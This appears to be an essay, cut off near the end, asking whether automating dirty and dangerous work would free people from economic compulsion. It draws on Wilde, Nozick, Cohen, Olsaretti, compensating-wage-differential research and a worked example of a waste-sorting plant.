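# Would automating necessary unpleasant work reduce the economic compulsion to do it?

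## The claim and what economic compulsion means

Every society depends on some work that few people would choose, such as clearing sewers, sorting rubbish and scrubbing hospital floors. Many people who do it took the job because they had no better way to pay for food and rent. For well over a century, writers have proposed giving such work to machines so that nobody would have to do it out of need. The main objection is that people who needed the wage would still need one after machines took over their jobs.

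Both the proposal and the objection appear in Oscar Wilde's 1891 essay *The Soul of Man under Socialism*. Wilde thought that people talked a great deal of nonsense about the dignity of manual labour. He called sweeping a slushy street crossing for eight hours in an east wind "a disgusting occupation" and could not see how anyone might do it with dignity. He wanted machines to do this work, and also to work in the coal mines, stoke the steamers, clean the streets, carry messages on wet days and do anything else "tedious or distressing". People would spend their time making or reading beautiful things, or simply looking at the world, while machinery did "all the necessary and unpleasant work".

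Wilde's condition was that the machines be owned in common. As things stood, he wrote, people began to starve as soon as they had invented a machine to do their work, and he blamed the property system. He imagined one man who owns a machine that does the work of five hundred. The five hundred lose their jobs, go hungry and take to thieving, while the owner keeps everything the machine produces and has five hundred times as much as he should. Wilde wrote, "Were that machine the property of all, everybody would benefit by it."

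In the essay, Wilde would first abolish private property, and with it the "Tyranny of want" that drives people who own nothing into work they dislike. He also rules out forcing people to work. Everyone must be free to choose their own work, and no inspector is to call each morning to check that citizens get up and labour. A society without poverty or forced labour would have trouble finding anyone to do unpleasant jobs such as sweeping a crossing in an east wind, so Wilde gives those jobs to machines. In his account, common ownership removes the economic compulsion, and machinery lets society manage without it. The claim that machines would remove the compulsion by themselves is different and stronger.

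Wilde's examples of people who already live freely fit this reading. According to him, Byron, Shelley, Browning, Victor Hugo and Baudelaire never did a day's work for hire because they had private means, so their freedom came from income rather than machines.

Later writers have called for full automation, but the claim also appears in more modest forms. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dirty work but someone hasn't got to do it anymore*, a short commentary from 2007, discussed Japanese robots for "dirty, dangerous and difficult" jobs such as cleaning toilets and serving food. It predicted that they would spread quickly once they could compete on price with minimum-wage labour, and compared them to the gadgets that had relieved people of housework. It did not discuss who would own the robots, but it warned that they would replace workers, above all young men unsuited to office jobs, who would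 swell an existing underclass.

### The argument and its two conclusions

Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Some unpleasant work is necessary, so someone or something must do it.
2. Many of the people who do it now do it for want of an acceptable alternative.
3. A machine can do it instead.
4. So, if machines take it over, need will force fewer people into it.

Necessary work is work whose results a society cannot or will not do without, such as sewage disposal, cleaning and care. Unpleasant work is work that most people would avoid at equal pay because it is dirty, dangerous, exhausting, monotonous or stigmatised. Many jobs fit only one of these definitions, such as surgery, which is necessary but which people compete to do, and telephone selling, which bores most of those who do it but which society could do without. People also disagree about which jobs are unpleasant.

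A task is necessary because people need its result, and a society can sometimes decide that it wants less of that result. A Boston Review essay on Helen Hester and Nick Srnicek's *After Work* gives their example of ironing, which would become an eccentric hobby, without any automation, if people stopped minding creases. A society could not make sewage work unnecessary by changing its standards in this way.

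Automation means transferring a task from a person to a machine or computer program. A job usually combines several tasks, so a machine may take over one and leave the job in place. Step 3 is therefore more secure for some kinds of work than for others. The Boston Review essay points out that Wilde's machines mine coal and clean streets but don't help with the laundry or feeding the baby. Hester and Srnicek think people exaggerate how far care resists automation, though they don't think a machine could or should do all care work. They report that paid care workers can name parts of their jobs they would gladly give to a machine.

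A machine that does a task faster also doesn't always leave people with less of it to do. The Oxford commentary's comparison with household gadgets is a poor one here. According to figures in the Boston Review essay, full-time housewives in the United States spent 52 hours a week on housework in 1924 and 55 in the 1960s, after decades of new appliances. Standards of cleanliness had risen as the equipment improved.

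The larger difficulty is that step 4 is ambiguous. It may mean that fewer people will work in unpleasant jobs, or that people in general will be under less pressure to accept whatever work is on offer. Either can happen without the other.

The number of people doing unpleasant work doesn't measure how many are economically compelled to do it, as Wilde's example of five hundred men replaced by a machine shows. Suppose all five hundred hated their job and did it only because they had no other way to live. After the machine arrives, none of them does that job, but they still have no acceptable way to live, so they will be at least as willing to take the next unpleasant job they are offered. Suppose instead that no machine arrives, but each man inherits enough to live on, and the employer keeps all five hundred only by paying them several times the old wage. The same number of men do the unpleasant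 job, but they no longer need it to live.

The two cases differ in the fallback, meaning what a person would live on without the job, whether that is another job, informal earnings, savings, family support or benefits. The first three steps support the conclusion about numbers fairly directly, at least for the particular job, because people don't do work that a machine has already done. The conclusion about pressure requires the further premise that the people who would have done the work have an acceptable fallback once it has gone. Wilde proposed to provide one through common ownership.

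The conclusion that fewer people would do unpleasant work still has some value by itself. A stoker replaced by a machine stops breathing coal dust in that boiler room, whatever else happens to him. But that conclusion only concerns exposure to bad work. Whether people are freer to refuse such work depends on what they could fall back on if they did.

### When a choice of job counts as forced

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who takes a filthy job to pay the rent, under no threat of violence, is "forced" to take it. Their disagreement affects what automation could be expected to relieve.

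Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of the free market and a minimal state, expected readers to object that workers with only terrible options do not really accept a wage voluntarily. He replied that whether a choice is voluntary depends on what limits the options. A choice is still voluntary if nature limits them, so someone who would rather fly unaided but has to walk still walks voluntarily. It is also voluntary if other people limit them, as long as those people had a right to act as they did.

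Nozick illustrates this with twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry. Everyone agrees on how desirable each member of the opposite sex is, from A down to Z. The two ranked A marry each other, so the two ranked B lose their first choices and marry each other, and so on down the line. The last woman and the last man can marry each other or stay single, though each would have preferred any of the twenty-five others. Nozick says they still marry voluntarily, because the others only exercised their right to choose. He then applies this reasoning to a worker, Z, who must work or starve because nothing that A to Y have done gives Z another option. He concludes that Z also chooses voluntarily if A to Y all acted voluntarily and within their rights.

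The example is probably persuasive partly because a person can live well enough unmarried. It is harder to say that someone isn't forced when the alternative is hunger. The British philosopher G. A. Cohen, in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), objected more generally that if people are forced only when someone has wronged them, then a justly sentenced criminal is not forced to be in prison. Cohen thought that absurd, and it is hard to disagree. Whether someone is forced to stay in a place is a separate question from whether anyone had the right to confine them.

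Serena Olsaretti leaves rights out of her definition of forced choice in *The free market, force and choice*, a chapter of her 2004 book *Liberty, Desert and the Market*. She holds that a choice is non-voluntary, or forced, if and only if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, and that what counts as acceptable is objective. She does not give a complete standard, but *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (Bornschein, 2022) reports her example that an option is unacceptable if it would leave a person unable to meet basic needs such as food, water or shelter.

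She also distinguishes being free from choosing voluntarily, using two cases that *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave because nobody would stop her, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die on the way. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence that nobody can get through. She is unfree to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there.

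The distinction supports an objection to Nozick, which Iwao Hirose sets out step by step in a review of *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*. An employer offers a badly paid, hazardous job to a worker who would otherwise starve. If the employer acts within his rights, he infringes none of the worker's rights and so does not make the worker unfree. If the worker is not unfree, the worker acts voluntarily. Olsaretti rejects this last inference. Like Daisy, the worker is free to leave but has no acceptable alternative, since refusing the job would mean starving.

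Economic compulsion can be defined fairly exactly as pressure to take a job because one has no acceptable way to live without it, though nobody threatens force. The lack of an acceptable alternative must be the person's reason for doing the job. As Bornschein explains, people who would keep the job even if they had acceptable alternatives do it voluntarily, even if their actual alternative is starvation. Two people can therefore clean the same sewer for the same wage while only one of them is under compulsion. This is another reason why the number of people in unpleasant jobs is a poor measure of how many are there against their will.

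Whether a choice is voluntary also depends on what the person believes. In one of Colburn's examples, a bank manager opens the safe for a robber whose gun, unknown to her, is empty. She could safely refuse, but she opens it because she believes she can't, so her choice is non-voluntary. A cleaner who has never heard of a benefit she could claim is in much the same position, because the benefit can't affect her choice.

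Colburn would also count an option as unacceptable only if it seriously harms the person choosing or others whose well-being that person treats as their own, which would presumably cover a parent's worry about feeding a child. An option does not become unacceptable merely because another is far better, so a well-paid job does not compel anyone just by being better than the alternatives. Both he and Olsaretti stress that adding options does not help unless the new ones are acceptable. Someone who can choose among ten dreadful jobs has more choice than someone with only one, but may be under just as much compulsion.

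Colburn's treatment of slow harms fits employment less well. He argues that a heavy drinker who gives up alcohol to avoid an early death does so voluntarily, because the choice he faces now is what counts, and one more drink would probably not kill him. Applied to work, this would mean that hardly anyone with a week's savings takes a job under compulsion, since refusing work today would not leave them hungry today. That seems too strict, because people take bad jobs to stop rent arrears from building up over months.

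Anthony de Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, objects that in Olsaretti's scheme people can be forced without anyone forcing them. He quotes her comparison between a man who hands over his money at gunpoint and a worker who sells his labour at any price because the alternative is unemployment. De Jasay is right that the two cases differ, since only the first involves someone who can be arrested. But this difference is mainly a reason for care in assigning blame, and it does not give the worker another option.

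Olsaretti argues that libertarians, who prize voluntary choice, ought to support a universal guaranteed minimum, because people need acceptable options before they can choose voluntarily. Bornschein replies that a libertarian could accept her definition and still reject the minimum, because the taxes that pay for it are themselves compulsory and letting a person starve, "however reprehensible", is not interference. He adds that a state which declined to enforce every contract made under need would shut the very poor out of ordinary dealings, making it harder for them to escape poverty. These are serious points about what a government may do, but they don't undermine Olsaretti's description of the worker's situation.

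According to a case summary by the legal site Caseon, India's Supreme Court held in 1982 that force includes compulsion by hunger and poverty, and that labour can be forced even if the workers accepted the job and received some pay. In a case about famine relief works in Rajasthan, the court held that anyone who works for less than the minimum wage is providing "forced labour" under the constitution. The reasoning is close to Olsaretti's, but the legal test is narrower. Under that test, a hungry person who takes a revolting job at exactly the minimum wage is not providing forced labour, despite being under economic compulsion.

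### One key and ten people

The discussion so far concerns one person's choice at a time, but Cohen noticed that something can be true of each worker and false of workers as a group. In a 1983 article, he asked whether people who own nothing but their ability to work are forced to sell it, given that some of them manage to stop, for instance by saving hard and opening a shop.

Cohen imagines ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them could, with some effort, pick it up and open the door, but the door will let only one person through before it closes for good. None of the ten tries to leave, and if one did, the others would not interfere. Each person is therefore free to leave, but only on condition that the others do not use the same freedom, since at least nine must stay. Cohen called this condition collective unfreedom.

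The philosopher George Brenkert disputed the claim that individual workers are not forced to sell their labor power, and Cohen (1985) defended it in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*. Cohen reasoned that there are more routes out of the working class than workers trying to take them, so each worker has a way out. That could stop being true if many more workers tried to leave at once.

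Cohen did not think the law kept people in the room. Modern capitalist states forbid slavery, so everyone has a legal right to work for nobody, as Cohen's later book *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) observes. But most people lack the power to use that right: "Some can live without subordinating themselves, but most cannot." Wilde's poets could live that way, but the five hundred men could not, either before or after the machine was introduced.

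### A machine that removes a job and adds no exit

Suppose an employer installs a machine that eliminates an unpleasant job, and nothing else changes. The worker gets no new job they find acceptable, no share of the income from the machine and no new benefit.

On Nozick's view, if everyone acted within their rights, the worker chose the old job voluntarily and will choose the next one voluntarily too, however much worse it is. The machine therefore relieved no compulsion, and its owner was entitled to buy it. Nozick could agree that the worker has had bad luck, and could welcome the end of a dangerous job. But if step 2 of the argument means that workers were forced, he would consider it false unless earlier theft or violence explains why they had so few options. The argument from automation to freedom therefore requires either that Nozick is wrong about force or that the background was unjust.

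On Olsaretti's view, the worker was compelled to do the job, and removing it does not end the compulsion. Automation removes one of the worker's options without making any of the others acceptable. If the worker then takes another bad job because the alternative is hunger, that choice is also forced. If there is no other job to take, one fewer person is in forced employment, but only because someone who had a bad way to make a living now has none. Olsaretti's definition applies to choices, so the number of forced choices can fall while a worker's life gets worse. The machine may also replace the other sewer cleaner, who liked the work, in which case a voluntarily held job disappears and no compulsion ends.

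If a machine does one of the chores in Cohen's room, the room may be a better place to be, but the door still lets out only one of the ten people. Displacement, the loss of a job because a machine has taken over its tasks, could even reduce the freedom each of them has individually. That freedom depended on there being more exits than people trying to use them, and workers who have just lost their jobs have a new reason to try. If enough of them want to open a shop or retrain for the same few decent posts, an exit that was once open to any one of them may be closed to most of them.

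The result changes if the machine does give people a way out of the unpleasant work. It might lower costs so far that new and better jobs appear, or its earnings might fund an income people can live on. Olsaretti would then count fewer forced choices, and more people could get through Cohen's door. Wilde's condition would provide the broadest way out, since five hundred people who own the machine together can live on what it makes.

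## Why unpleasant jobs go to people with few alternatives

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that wages are higher in jobs that are harder, dirtier or considered less honourable. In his account, a journeyman tailor earned less than a journeyman weaver because the tailor's work was much easier. Anyone free to choose between two trades would pick the more pleasant one at equal pay, so employers in the less pleasant trade have to offer more. If labour markets work this way, people who clear sewers are paid extra because the work is unpleasant, and poverty need have little to do with who takes the job.

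Economists call this extra money a compensating wage differential. It is how much more an unpleasant or dangerous job would have to pay to attract people with equally good alternatives. Most of the problems with Smith's argument come from that last condition, which is easy to overlook.

### Who takes the bad jobs in theory

The American economist Sherwin Rosen expressed Smith's idea mathematically in 1974 and 1986. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a job in his model as a tied sale, in which workers sell their labour and at the same time buy the attributes of the job. The wage therefore combines the price of the labour with the price of those attributes. A clerk accepts a lower wage for a quiet office, and a tanner earns extra for putting up with the smell.

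Mas (2025), in *Non-Wage Amenities*, a review of research on what people value in a job besides pay, uses a simple model in which every job is either safe or dangerous. Workers differ in how much pay they would give up for safety, and firms differ in what it would cost them to make their jobs safe. As the extra pay for danger rises, more workers accept dangerous jobs, while more firms find it cheaper to remove the danger than to pay for it. The extra pay settles at the level where the number of workers willing to take dangerous jobs equals the number of such jobs that firms still offer. That level is just enough to persuade the most reluctant worker who takes one. The others mind danger less but receive the same extra pay, so they are better off than they would be in safe jobs.

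In this model, dangerous work goes to the people who mind it least. Mas cites a study that supports this, which found that single parents are more averse to risky occupations than other workers of the same sex. But in earlier research, he and Amanda Pallais found that people who would give up a lot of pay to avoid irregular schedules set by their employer were no less likely to have such schedules. Those people's preferences can't explain why they had these schedules.

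Bender and Mridha suggest that employers can pay less for bad jobs when workers who turn them down may end up with no job at all. The standard theory assumes that workers can always find a job without the unwanted feature, so employers with bad conditions must pay extra. Bender and Mridha used local unemployment rates to represent the risk of joblessness in American survey data, and found that it can greatly lower estimates of this extra pay.

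### A waste-sorting plant

An invented example makes the effect of unequal alternatives easier to follow. Suppose people will sort waste by hand only if it pays at least 1.8 times their fallback, the income they would have without the job. The lowest pay they will accept is their reservation wage. Writing *k* for the multiple:

reservation wage = *k* × fallback, with *k* = 1.8

Someone who can get an ordinary job at $120 a day won't sort waste for less than $216, while someone whose only other income is $50 a day from informal work, perhaps street selling, will do it for $90. Both require 1.8 times what they could otherwise earn, so their reservation wages differ only because their alternatives do.

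A plant offers $95 a day and hires 100 people, for a wage bill of $9,500 a day. All of them have only informal earnings to fall back on, because anyone who can get an ordinary job turns down $95. To fill the same 100 places with people who could get ordinary jobs, the plant would have to pay at least $216 each, or $21,600 a day. It saves at least $12,100 a day by hiring people who lack that alternative.

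Smith's reasoning still applies to each sorter separately. A sorter earns $45 a day more than she could on the street, and she would refuse the job for less than an extra $40. But she earns $25 a day less than someone in an ordinary job who never touches rubbish. An economist who compared average pay in the two jobs would find that the dirtier one pays less and might conclude that nobody is paid extra for the dirt.

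The sorters would take a $120 job if they could get one. They might lack a qualification, a work permit or childcare, or there might be no vacancies. If $50 a day doesn't cover food and rent, they are also under economic compulsion, even though the plant pays each of them $5 more than her reservation wage.

A fixed multiple is a simplification, because someone about to lose her flat might sort waste for $60 this week even if she would normally demand more. But it can be used to calculate who will refuse. At $95 a day, anyone with a fallback above about $52.78 will turn the job down, and a $3 rise in the sorters' own daily fallback would be enough to make them refuse too.

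Pay also depends on how many employers want the same workers. If several plants competed for sorters, each could attract staff from the others by paying slightly more, and wages would rise towards what a sorter's work is worth to a plant. A plant with no rivals nearby can hire sorters for barely more than $90. Economists call this ability to hold down wages monopsony power.

Employers can have some of this power even in a large city, because finding a new job takes time and luck. In the job search models that Mas reviews, equally able workers end up in jobs of unequal value. A firm that can provide good conditions cheaply makes more from each worker, so it offers a better job overall to attract and keep staff. More pleasant jobs therefore tend to pay better too, and workers in the worst jobs have to wait for a better one to open up.

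Low-paid workers would probably have worse conditions even if employers competed perfectly. Mas gives the example of an office chair that costs $200 more than a less comfortable one. In a competitive market, the employer buys the better chair only if the worker would give up $200 of pay for it. People usually want more comfort and safety as they get richer, so a well-paid worker gets the chair, while a worker who is behind on rent would rather have the cash.

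### What happens to pay in dangerous jobs

Most attempts to measure compensating differences have used the risk of death at work. Governments need to know what people would pay for a small reduction in that risk to weigh the benefits of safety rules against the costs. If workers demand an extra $900 to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 such workers receive $9 million between them, and on average one dies. Officials use figures like this $9 million as the value of preventing a death.

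The estimates have never fitted the theory well. According to *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality*, the best summary of the early research is Charles Brown's 1980 conclusion that it offered "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions". In *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, a review of the evidence since then, Lavetti (2023) attributes part of the disagreement to the methods. Studies that compare different people at one time can't observe everything that makes someone productive, and more productive people tend to get jobs that are both safer and better paid. Economists reduced this problem by following the same people from job to job, but this introduced another problem, because workers can't move freely and don't change jobs at random.

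Research on Brazil shows how much the method matters. Lavetti and Schmutte (2018), in *Estimating Compensating Wage Differentials with Endogenous Job Mobility*, matched workers to their employers using records of jobs from 2003 to 2010. Mas lists the estimates they obtained for a job with one extra death a year per 1,000 full-time workers. Converted from logarithms into percentages, they are roughly as follows:

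| What the comparison allows for | Difference in pay |
|---|---|
| Nothing besides the risk | 16% lower |
| Education, experience, race, occupation and industry | 32% higher |
| The above, plus fixed differences between workers | 4% higher |
| Preferred estimate, which also allows for differences between employers | 19% higher |

The first estimate of the extra pay for dangerous work is negative because less skilled workers do more of the dangerous jobs. Controlling for education and occupation makes it positive. Controlling for each worker's unobserved ability should raise it further, but instead reduces it almost to zero. Lavetti and Schmutte suggest that the job ladder is the likely explanation. Jobs at the bottom are unsafe, unpleasant and badly paid, so someone who moves up gains both pay and safety. Comparing people before and after such moves makes it look as though workers give up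 no pay for safety.

The preferred estimate is fairly good evidence that Smith's effect exists, since riskier jobs pay more than safer ones with similar employers. But that is little help to a worker who can't get hired by a good employer. An outsider comparing dangerous jobs with safe ones would see something closer to the raw figure, which is 16% less pay for the dangerous jobs.

There are also reasons to distrust the many published studies that find clearly higher pay for riskier jobs. Mas describes tests on three datasets that Black, Galdo and Liu carried out for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 2003. Small changes in method caused large changes in the estimated extra pay for risk, and many of the estimates were negative. Researchers and journals have tended to favour results that look reasonable, so the published estimates agree with one another more than the data justify.

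In Europe there is even less sign that workers are paid extra for danger. Ferreira, Martínez-de-Morentin and Erro-Garcés (2024), in *Measuring Job Risks When Hedonic Wage Models Do Not Do the Job*, combined accident statistics with surveys of about 34,000 employees from 2010 and 2015. Workers in industries with above-average death rates earned €8.27 an hour, compared with €10.19 for the rest. After the researchers adjusted for education, occupation, industry and many other factors, pay was still about 0.3% lower for each extra death per 10,000 workers. The negative link came from workers who did not feel very well informed about the risks of their jobs, but even the best informed were not clearly paid more for danger. Because the death rates were averages for whole industries, a mining company's accountant was counted as facing the same risk as its miners, which may hide some of the miners'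 extra pay.

Ferreira and colleagues also looked at job satisfaction. If pay fully made up for danger, people in dangerous jobs should be as satisfied as similar people in other jobs. Those who thought their work endangered their health or safety scored about a quarter of a point lower on a four-point scale, and adjusting for pay did not change the gap. Part of the gap may arise because people who dislike their jobs for other reasons are quicker to call them dangerous. Recorded death rates had a much weaker link with satisfaction.

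Extra pay for bad conditions seems to rise when workers can more easily leave. *The Changing Value of Employment and Its Implications* (Alonzo and Gallipoli, 2023) estimated a model of the American labour market and found that compensating differences had risen on average since 1980, particularly in occupations where workers had become more mobile. The result depends on the model, but it fits the example of the plant, where pay would have to rise if the sorters could find work elsewhere.

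### Who does the work

Workers with low pay also tend to have bad working conditions. According to Mas, benefits such as health insurance and paid leave made up more than twice as large a share of total compensation at the 80th percentile of the US wage distribution as at the 20th. Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2023) found in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States* that taking working conditions into account often widens the pay gaps between racial groups and between more and less educated workers. If Smith's effect dominated, good conditions would partly make up for low pay and the gaps would narrow.

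In many countries, waste work falls to people with low social status. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) reports that refuse and recycling collectors in the United States suffer injuries and illnesses at 3.6 times the national average rate. The rates are probably much higher in the Global South, where more than 75% of waste workers have informal jobs. Waste collectors there are often rural migrants or members of minorities. In India they are more likely to be Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste system, and in many Muslim-majority countries a disproportionate share are non-Muslims. Among collectors, men tend to gather the valuable metals while women gather paper and glass.

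In Japan, employers have long relied on migrants and on burakumin, a group descended from outcasts, for jobs that the Japanese call "dirty, hard and dangerous". Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, trace the robotics phrase "dirty, dangerous and dull" to this expression. They argue that employers can maintain bad conditions because workers fear losing their jobs or, if undocumented or on a work visa, being deported. Workers who risk deportation have a very poor fallback even when there are plenty of vacancies, because leaving the job may mean leaving the country.

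Nobody knows exactly how unequal the danger is. Few countries publish injury figures by migration status or informal employment, as Nakajima and colleagues point out, and some studies estimate that official records miss up to 70% of workplace injuries. Workers may be afraid to report an injury, and many systems count only injuries that lead to time off, which some workers may be unable to afford. Injuries to people with the fewest alternatives therefore probably go uncounted most often.

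### Whether the work is unpleasant by nature

Smith listed dirtiness and dishonour together, but a job is dishonourable only if other people look down on it, whereas sewage smells bad in any society. The case for automating a job is stronger when more of its unpleasantness comes from the work itself, because people can change conditions and attitudes without a machine.

Robotics researchers often justify their machines by saying they will take over dull, dirty and dangerous work, but they have given little attention to why people do that work. Nakajima and colleagues examined 919 robotics publications from 1980 to 2024 that used the phrase. Only 25 (2.7%) defined any of its three terms, and 80 (8.7%) named a specific job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. Many people compete to become pilots, so researchers can class a job as dull, dirty or dangerous even when the people who do it had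 alternatives.

Nakajima and colleagues take their definitions from the social sciences. Dangerous work causes injury or a risk of harm. Dull work is repetitive and gives the worker little autonomy. Dirty work carries a physical, social or moral taint, so it includes the work of prison officers and debt collectors as well as refuse collectors. The taint depends heavily on what people think of the job. Funeral directors and butchers both handle dead bodies, but Americans rate funeral directors relatively high in prestige and butchers relatively low.

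Outsiders can also be wrong about what a job is like. Refuse collectors in the United States do repetitive work, and only 39% say they have freedom to decide their tasks, priorities or goals. Yet in studies, collectors say they like the variety, the company of their crew and the people they meet on their rounds. An automatic side-loading truck would protect their backs, but it needs only a driver, who would spend the day alone in the cab operating a joystick.

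Riek and Irani argue that many jobs are dirty or dull mainly because of how employers organise them and how others regard them. Caring for children or old people can be safe and satisfying if carers have proper equipment, enough time, decent pay and respect for their skill. A dull job becomes more interesting when workers control the pace, do it together or alternate it with something else. Riek and Irani accept that robots are well suited to cleaning up hazardous waste and clearing mines from war zones, because managing the work differently would not make the waste or the mines harmless.

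They also cite research in which sanitation workers, gravediggers and oil rig workers usually see themselves positively. This is a good reason to ask workers before automating their jobs, but it is weaker evidence that the jobs are good. People who hated the work may have left before they could be studied, and those who can't leave have a strong reason to find something in it to be proud of. Workers' circumstances also differ. New York's sanitation workers have long-standing mutual aid groups, while 80% of waste pickers in a study of Bogotá and Durban reported repeated harassment in public.

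*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent survey of what workers want machines to do. Between January and May 2025, the researchers asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. They first prompted people to think about whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared for their job. Each person then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would want an AI system to do the whole task for them. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks, but 4 or higher for only about 7%.

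In 69% of the favourable responses, people said that automation would free their time for more valuable work. They mentioned repetitiveness in 47% and stress in about 26%. These reasons mostly reflect the wishes of people who expect to keep their job and do less of its tedious part. Respondents were not asked whether they would still want automation if it did their whole job and their pay stopped. The survey covered only computer tasks, not physical robots, so it doesn't show whether anyone wants a machine to sort rubbish or empty bedpans.

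Together, these studies suggest that the case for using machines is strongest where the material itself is harmful, as with mines, toxic waste and some of what arrives at a sorting plant. There is more room for other remedies when the harm comes from boredom, haste or other people's contempt.

### Better conditions, shorter hours and shared duty

The most obvious remedy is to improve conditions, which would lower *k* because people would demand less pay to do a less unpleasant job. Suppose gloves, guards and ventilation reduced *k* at the plant from 1.8 to 1.5. The sorters would be safer and more comfortable, but their reservation wage would fall from $90 to $75, and a plant without competitors could cut their pay. The same people would still do the work, since anyone with a $120 alternative would want $180. A wage of $95 would attract such a person only if *k* fell below 0.8, which would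 make sorting rubbish more pleasant than the ordinary job.

In practice the loss of pay seems small. Mas discusses two studies of safety inspections that officials assigned at random. One found that inspections by California's safety agency reduced injuries by 9%, with no significant effect on payroll. The other, of American manufacturing plants, found that hourly pay fell by 2% to 3% after an inspection. When Germany banned smoking indoors, the daily earnings of marginally employed workers in bars and restaurants fell by 2.5%. Most workers would probably accept a loss of that size for fewer injuries or cleaner air, though no one asked them. Attempts at improvement can also leave workers less satisfied, as happened when a trial in Bangladesh required clothing factories to set up safety committees.

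Riek and Irani want better pay as well as better conditions. At $216 a day, people who could get ordinary jobs would start applying to the plant. The people sorting the waste would then have chosen the job over a decent alternative. The present sorters might not be among them, because an employer with many applicants can pick those with more schooling or better references.

In his 1888 novel *Looking Backward*, the American writer Edward Bellamy proposed compensating people for unpleasant work with shorter hours. The state employs everyone and gives each person an equal share of the national income, whatever their job. Officials adjust hours until every trade attracts enough volunteers, so miners work very short days and people in comfortable trades work long ones. A job that nobody would do even for ten minutes a day would remain undone. This is close to Smith's theory with the inequality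 of fallbacks removed, because the workers themselves decide how bad a job is and none of them needs it more than another does.

If the rule about 1.8 times the fallback also holds for hourly pay, someone who earns $120 for eight hours in an ordinary job would accept a waste-sorting shift of about four hours and 27 minutes for the same $120. The plant would then need 180 people to do the work of 100, and its wage bill would be $21,600 a day, the same as for 100 such people working full time at $216. Bellamy's remedy of shorter shifts is therefore no cheaper than fair pay, though it may be easier on people's bodies, since the last hours of an exhausting shift are usually the worst. It does less to reduce danger, because the total time spent near the machinery is unchanged. Accidents would be spread over more people without necessarily becoming rarer.

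Bellamy also relied on legal compulsion. His citizens must serve in the state's industrial army from age 21 to 45, and anyone who persistently refuses goes to prison on bread and water. They can refuse a particular job without going hungry, but they can't refuse to work at all, a freedom Wilde thought everyone should have.

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the American philosopher Michael Walzer argued that societies hand the burden of hard and dirty work to people they already look down on, who then lose further respect for doing it. He thought everyone should do at least a little of this work, partly as a symbol, so that it would no longer mark out a class of people, though he did not expect everyone to take a turn at every job. He also discussed San Francisco's refuse collectors, who owned their company as a cooperative and so did dirty work without a boss.

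Sharing the plant's work among the town's adults would take little of each person's time. The plant needs 100 people a day, or 25,000 days of work over a year of 250 working days. In a town with 10,000 adults able to work, each would owe two and a half days a year. Beginners would be slower than the present sorters and more likely to get hurt, so the idea suits sweeping and washing up much better than anything dangerous. It would also cost more than it seems to, because a conscript gives up a day's work worth $120, while a sorter gives up only $50 of street earnings.

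The present sorters have more to lose. If the townspeople took turns doing the sorting, each present sorter would do her two and a half days and otherwise go back to living on $50 a day instead of $95, as she would if the plant bought a machine. Bellamy's citizens would not have this problem, because they would receive the same share of the national income even if there were no rubbish left to sort.

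## When an employer replaces unpleasant work with a machine

Employers usually buy machines to save money, so they will replace a worker if the machine costs less than the labour. The unpleasantness of the job matters only if it makes the labour more expensive. At the waste-sorting plant, it adds little to the cost of labour because the sorters have so little else to live on.

To compare a machine with a wage, the employer needs both in the same unit. One such unit is the worker-day, the amount of work one person does in a day:

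machine cost per worker-day = (yearly share of the purchase price + interest + power, repairs and attendants) ÷ worker-days replaced in a year

Suppose a manufacturer offers the plant sorting machines that cost $110 per worker-day replaced. Replacing all 100 sorters would cost $11,000 a day, more than the $9,500 the plant pays them in wages, so it keeps the sorters. If it had to hire people who could get ordinary jobs, it would pay $216 each, or $21,600 a day, and the machines would save it $10,600 a day. The plant therefore saves money by automating only if it can't hire people who are desperate for work.

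Economic compulsion can therefore delay the automation that is supposed to end it. If the machine's cost fell by 3% a year, it would take about five years to drop below $95. A plant with no competitors nearby could then cut pay to $90, the least the sorters will accept, and delay the purchase for nearly two more years. If the sorters' street earnings fell from $50 to $40 a day, they would accept as little as $72, and it would take about 14 years for the machine to become cheaper.

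If the sorters had better alternatives, the plant would buy the machine sooner. Once their fallback passes about $53 a day, the plant has to raise their pay above $95 to keep them. Once it passes about $61, they want more than $110, and the plant replaces them with the machine. Some writers expect universal payments to encourage automation for this reason. Better working conditions have the opposite effect. The sorters would accept $75 a day in a cleaner and safer plant, which would give the plant less reason to buy the machine.

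The plant also ignores any cost that falls on someone else. If injuries and illness cost each sorter an average of $20 a day in lost earnings and medical bills, the total cost of hand sorting is $115 per worker-day, which is more than the machine costs. But the plant pays only $95 of that unless the law makes it compensate the sorters.

Comparing costs can't settle whether poverty should determine who handles a society's rubbish. A sorter gives up $50 of street earnings and would want another $40 to put up with the dirt, so her day's work costs her $90, not counting injuries. The machine uses up $110 worth of materials and other people's labour, so an economist might say that the plant is right to wait. But someone with a $120 job would want an extra $96 to put up with the same dirt, so the comparison gives the sorter's discomfort less weight because she is poor.

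### Canal boats and mines

Marx began the chapter on machinery in *Capital Volume One* (1867) with John Stuart Mill's doubt that the inventions made so far had lightened anyone's daily toil. Marx replied that employers had never installed machines for that purpose. Employers wanted to make goods more cheaply and keep more of what the workers produced.

Later in the chapter, Marx reported that women in England still sometimes hauled canal boats in place of horses. Employers knew what a horse cost to keep, while women from what he called the surplus population, people without regular work, cost next to nothing. He added that Americans had invented a stone-breaking machine that the English didn't use, because the men who broke stones by hand earned so little that the machine would have raised costs. Marx gave no wages or prices for the canal boats and said the practice was only occasional, so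 the example is better evidence that employers could reason this way than that many did.

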